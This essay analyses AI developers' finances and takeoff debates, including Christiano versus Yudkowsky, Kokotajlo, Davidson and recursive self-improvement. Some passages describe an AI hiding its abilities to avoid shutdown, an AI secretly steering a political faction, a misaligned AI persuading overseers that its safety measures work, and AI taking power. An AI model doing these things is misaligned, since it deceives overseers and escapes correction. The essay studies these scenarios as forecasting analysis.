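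By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, of which $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027, Observer reported. Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That implies an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above the November run rate of $81 billion. Other arrangements with no fixed price could cost a further $150 billion to $175 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

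If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, it would fall roughly $205 billion short of the company's commitments and other expenses. Revenue over that period would total about $344 billion, while the commitments come to $451.6 billion. Expenses other than computing would add about $97 billion if they continued at the third-quarter rate of about $5.7 billion a quarter, which excludes the charge for matching employees' donations.

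Anthropic had $131.8 billion at the end of September and initially expected to raise another $84.6 billion after fees by selling shares, for a total of about $216 billion. With that, it could just barely pay its bills until the end of 2030 without growing, but it would have almost nothing left for larger orders.

The long contracts would also delay the effect of a slump on research. Compute that Anthropic ordered in 2026 will keep arriving for years, and the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $270 billion however much it uses. If customers didn't want that compute, Anthropic might as well use it for research.

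It can still cancel some orders. The Indian Express (2026) reports that either side can end a deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in early 2027. At full delivery the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling would save a lot of money but also remove a lot of compute.

### The autumn of 2026

In October 2026, AI shares fell around the world. Investors doubted that spending on data centres would earn enough soon enough, and borrowing had become more expensive. In about a week, some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

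The fall made it more expensive for companies to raise money, but they could still do so. A company worth $2 trillion has to sell 5 percent of itself to raise $100 billion, and one worth $1.5 trillion has to sell 6.7 percent. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November and sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. They opened at $111.50 on the first day and then fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A leading developer with fast-growing sales could therefore still raise a record sum during a period of doubt, though one with weak sales might not have been able to.

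OpenAI is a harder test because it loses much more money. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion in cash through 2029, including roughly $17 billion in 2026. Its adjusted operating losses were $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Operating losses aren't the same as cash burn, but the forecast now looks low. With sales below target and its own listing postponed until 2027, OpenAI would probably have to slow its research sooner than Anthropic if investors provided less money.

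### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors in earlier booms lost large sums on networks that remained useful. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies had already started construction and shareholders had promised to pay for it, so construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about 7 percent of national income. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850.

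The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s resembled Amodei's example more closely. American telephone companies laid cable on the widespread belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or more than 12-fold a year. According to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, traffic was roughly doubling every year. Over two years, the first rate multiplies traffic by nearly 160 and the second by four. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest companies involved, went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies later bought unused fibre cheaply, which helped carry online video and cloud computing.

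Chips would hold their value less well after a crash than railway track or cables. Track can last for decades, and a company can send more data through an old cable by replacing the equipment at each end. But newer chips soon do more work for the same money and electricity. If new chips do twice as much per dollar every two years, one that sits unused for four years is worth no more than a quarter of its original price. Chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully, so only a small part of the investment, such as the building and its power supply, would last like track.

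A crash could, however, make research cheaper for the first few years. Bankrupt developers' chips would still work, and if the price of renting chips halved, a surviving developer could get the same compute for half the money. Better algorithms would also remain useful, as railway track did after railway crashes.

Suppose a crash stopped the growth of compute for three years, after which it again grew threefold a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year throughout, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 4.6 years instead of 3.1, a delay of a year and a half. If they improved only 1.5-fold a year during the pause, the delay would be about two and a half years. A longer loss of confidence would cause a much longer delay. AI research went through lean periods lasting years after disappointments in the 1970s and 1980s. If compute stopped growing for ten years while algorithms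 improved 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be about eight years.

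## Whether AI can be transformative before it is widely used

Slow adoption could delay transformative AI even if developers never run short of money, because a system has to be used to have an effect. But very few users might be enough. One government, or the developer itself, might use a system to change an economy or a balance of power before most firms had bought it.

### The 2021 debate

In an online chat they later published, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about what would happen to the world economy before AI became far more powerful than people. Christiano predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate. He expected this enormous boom while AI was still well short of its full power. He reasoned that before anyone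 builds an incredibly powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will use it because it is so valuable.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay close to its usual path until AI killed everyone, partly because he thought regulation would slow deployment. When Christiano imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, Yudkowsky replied, "I expect bureaucratic obstacles to prevent much GDP per se from resulting from this." He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is for permission. He thought a company whose AI could end the world could also build a true self-driving car, but that regulators would approve the car a few years too late.

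Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and power lines. Some places would refuse to build such things, but he found refusal "kind of improbable as a prediction for the whole world."

Yudkowsky also thought AI might cross a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. A small improvement in design could make a similar difference to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's reply with a company that has excellent products but no sales department. It could multiply its sales overnight by opening one, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years. Christiano expects AI developers to miss few gains this large, because they want their systems to be useful. The article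 also describes another of Yudkowsky's reasons. An AI might hide its abilities to avoid being switched off, so the economy would not benefit from them.

Events since then do not clearly favour either Christiano or Yudkowsky. Christiano guessed that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, would soon earn up to $10 million a year and that its value would then double annually, which gives at most $320 million after five doublings. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in about $17 billion, much of it from software development. Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as coding. But large sales came before any system could do all human work, which fits Christiano's general picture better. Nobody can yet test the forecast about world output, because the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic are only about 0.1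 percent of it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view rules out almost nothing until the very end. That makes the view hard to test, though it could still be true.

The long history of world output supports Christiano's view. According to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a half and a third as long as the one before, and the change has been smaller since then. The latest doubling took 19 years. If the next took one year, growth would have sped up by a factor of 19 in one step, far more than at any point in this record. But power can shift from one group to another without any change in output.

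### Power before growth

Kokotajlo argues that we should watch for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, rather than for economic growth. AI's abilities would cause both that loss and any economic boom, but different abilities might cause each, and after different delays. He therefore sees no reason to expect the two events at the same time, and thinks one could come years before the other.

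High running costs could keep a transformative AI from being widely used. Kokotajlo imagines a very capable AI that costs $1 million a day to run and secretly directs a political faction. At $365 million a year, it would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a government could afford it. In another scenario, a human-level AI costs $10,000 an hour, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. Hardly any firm would use it, so economic output would barely change, but a state could still run 100 copies for $2 billion a year.

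Speeding up economic growth may also take longer than seizing power. To speed up the world economy, people have to design and test new products and build factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI with harmful aims might not need to take over. Kokotajlo thinks it could be enough for the AI to persuade those in charge that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were too cautious. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems secret, in which case those systems would not appear in sales figures.

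Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. This is a good example of power changing hands before growth rises. It is a poor example of a technology changing the world before it is widely used, because Europeans had been using guns and ocean-going ships for generations. Smallpox and local allies also did much to defeat the Aztecs. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison and says his arguments are not conclusive. The atomic bomb is a closer precedent for a technology giving power without wide use, though building it took a large industrial economy.

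Kokotajlo shows that this order of events is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. If it happened, it could meet even the loose definition of transformative AI. A small group that used AI to take permanent control of a major government would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, even if no factory had adopted AI.

### Using AI to build AI

An AI developer can use its own models for research. If the current model speeds up that research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. This doesn't require any outside firm to adopt the models, although someone still has to pay for the compute.

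In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and it published the figure a few weeks before filing to sell shares, when it had a reason to show rapid progress. The share can't keep rising this fast for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent and the remaining work may be harder to hand over.

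Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. That roughly fits with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent as long, and progress would be 35 percent faster. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with work it does not lead and the time people spend supervising the work it does.

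At Anthropic, AI has sped up coding so much that human review is now the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the same bottleneck, though its headline gives a higher share. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall. It sees itself on a path where AI makes small companies enormously productive while people still choose the direction, and it treats AI that fully improves itself as a further possibility.

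Whether such a process could keep itself going depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. In the model, the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

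Suppose, with invented figures, that a model that is 1 percent better raises research output by 0.4 percent, and that 1 percent more research output makes the next model 1.25 percent better. The product *r* is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. An initial improvement of 10 percent then leads to another 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Ignoring compounding, the total is

10 / (1 − *r*) = 20 percent.

If *r* is 0.8, the total is 50 percent, and if it is 0.9, the total is 100 percent. If *r* is 1 or more, the improvements don't die away, and they continue until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. The threshold at 1 is the same kind as in Yudkowsky's reactor.

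A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. Modest gains today are weak evidence that the threshold is far away. In the example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 30 points to the total, but raising it to 1 removes the limit.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" from "broad" abilities. AI might get better at tests of AI research without getting better at other valuable work. A laboratory could then have a powerful feedback loop that does little for medicine, law or construction.

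### What a laboratory can't practise

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes the strongest case that AI must be widely used before it can be transformative. Reed predicts that automated researchers confined to a data centre would mostly learn to do well on their own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

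Reed argues that most skills require practice, and that developers have little for their models to practise on. Programming is an exception because the internet contains huge numbers of programs, which are examples of the work itself. For running a company or negotiating, it mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A better learning method would still need some examples, though fewer.

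He doubts that simulations can fill the gap. To simulate the market for a new product, an AI would need to know how customers will react, which the customers themselves may not know until they see it. An isolated AI would also struggle to tell whether it was improving. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. A test of how well an AI would run a company would probably be even less reliable.

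Patel reaches a similar conclusion and expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a version he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, copies of an AI work in different jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model. A nurse can't pass on thirty years of experience to every other nurse overnight, but an AI might come close. On this account, slow adoption would delay improvements in AI as well as its effects, because developers would have less of the on-the-job experience they need to improve their models.

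Both writers cite developers' spending as evidence. Reed points to the company Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building a practice environment to correct one weakness in a model. Patel asks why developers would pay to teach models to use Excel or a web browser if they expected AI to be able to learn such things by itself soon. One answer is that these skills bring in customers now, even if an AI that learns better will make the training unnecessary in three years.

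Patel also mentions some evidence against the value of wide use. He notes that earlier advantages expected to grow with use, including data from chatbot conversations, have so far done little to reduce competition between developers. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales. Perhaps chatbot conversations are a poor record of real work, or current models can't learn enough from them.

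A system may also need real practice without needing wide use. Reed accepts that developers could recreate parts of the economy themselves or take over one industry at a time, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. How many users a developer needs depends partly on how rare the important lessons are. A trial with 10,000 cases a year is enough for common problems, but a problem that occurs once in 100,000 cases will come up only about once a decade. In a product with 100 million cases a year, the same problem will come up about 1,000 times a year.

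The table gives a rough view of what a laboratory can practise without customers.

| Skill | What shows whether the AI succeeded | What a laboratory can practise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules of the game | All of it |
| Formal mathematics | A program that checks proofs | Nearly all of it, except judging which results matter |
| Programming | Automatic tests | Much of it, though users may reject code that passes |
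| AI research | The results of training runs | Much of it, if there is enough compute |
| Finding flaws in software | Whether an attack works on a copy | Much of it for public software, little for private networks |
| Persuasion | How people respond | Whatever it can try on paid volunteers |
| Treating patients | The patients' health, sometimes years later | Little |
| Running a company | Customers, staff and rivals | Little, unless the laboratory starts one |

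A laboratory can largely practise some skills on its own, including AI research and breaking into computers. These skills could greatly affect the balance of power, but most people's jobs depend on skills that are harder to practise in a laboratory. AI could therefore become dangerous or strategically decisive without being widely used, while still needing experience in ordinary jobs before it could change them.

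That conclusion could be wrong if automated researchers invented a much better way of learning. An AI that needed only a few weeks to learn each new job would not need years of wide use first. Reed replies that researchers couldn't tell a good general learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But a large developer already has some of those problems in its own legal, finance, hiring and sales departments. These problems might be varied enough to show whether an AI could learn an unfamiliar job, even though they would not teach it medicine.

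### When unused capability builds up

The longer AI improves while its use is held back, the more change could happen at once. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, studied the gap between AI's abilities and its use in 2023 and summarised his findings in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects grow.

Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute. His starting point is AI that could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably put it to work within a year. He guesses that AI able to do all of those tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. The time this takes depends on the growth rate:

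| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.7 |
| 20 times | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 2.0 |

He expects growth of more than 5 times a year and thinks it could reach 100 times. His middle estimate for the whole step is about three years. In his simulations, using AI in AI research shortens the time by a factor of about 2.5, so without it the step would take seven or eight years.

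Davidson weakly expects use to spread more slowly than abilities improve, provided the AI reliably does what people want. He guesses that the share of economic tasks AI actually does would take about ten years to rise from 20 percent to over 95 percent. Organisations take time to change, workers resist, and people hesitate to let machines make important decisions. If use and abilities began rising at the same time, and use rose evenly, AI would be doing only about 43 percent of tasks when it first became able to do all the cognitive ones.

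Developers could widen the gap on purpose. A company might earn more in the long run by using its best model to build a better one than by selling it. Davidson suggests that once the gains from research ran out, the company would start selling, and AI's effects could then grow extremely fast.

A delay can make change more abrupt. Suppose the share of an occupation's work that AI can do rises by 10 percentage points a year. In one country, employers start using AI for each part of the work a year after it becomes able to do it. In another, the law bans the use of AI until the end of year 5, and employers then catch up with the first country in two years.

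| End of year | Share of work AI can do | Share it does with a one-year lag | Share it does after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 7 | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Both countries reach the same outcome, but the second makes the whole change in two years. If a fifth of staff leave each year, employers in the first country can avoid dismissals by not replacing everyone who leaves, while those in the second must dismiss about 26 of every 100 workers. The ban delayed the start of the change by four years, but it gave everyone less time to notice problems while they were small.

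In this example, the change after the delay is abrupt only because one decision ends the delay. Legal bans and developers' restrictions can end suddenly in this way. But if AI goes unused because thousands of firms have old records and unsuitable routines, no single decision can remove those obstacles, and its effects will probably still spread slowly.

Christiano saw a similar danger in AI research. He told Yudkowsky that a very sudden acceleration was likely "if people refuse or are unable to use AI to accelerate AI progress" and then change their minds. Anthropic's figures suggest that this kind of unused capability was not building up in 2026, because the company was already giving its models a growing share of the research.

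Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to take power from humanity. That amount is about 23 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, though revenue is not the same as economic effect. He thought a smaller contribution was unlikely because $3 trillion corresponds to about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60 percent of them before it could take over. He warned that the 15 percent estimate was especially uncertain.

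### The restricted models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated that an early version would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, the estimate was about 12 hours. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that this measure has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, going from 12 to 16 hours would take a little under two months. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, so the gap between the two models may have been much larger.

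OpenAI restricted one of a model's skills instead of withholding the whole model. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its safety rules. It began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities. Customers can still use Astra for other work, so the restriction holds back little of its economic value.

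These cases fit Christiano's expectation that developers will sell whatever is useful, except that both companies gave up some sales of a valuable capability because they thought it was dangerous. The cases also show that an AI system can matter to the security of millions of people while only a few organisations have full access to it, although neither model has had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution.

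The restrictions could end suddenly, since a company can change its model's refusals within a day, or a rival could release a similar model without restrictions. The effect may still be less abrupt than when a complete ban ends, because organisations with early access can use the models to find and repair flaws. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program and its maintainers repair 15 a month. After six months, an attacker with the same model would find only ten of them in an up-to-date copy.

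Defenders may not have much longer than that. Epoch AI's estimates put open models about three months to a year behind the best closed ones, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its restrictions. A repair also protects only the computers that have installed it. A hospital that takes a year to update its machines could be vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks for most of that time, even if it has never used AI.
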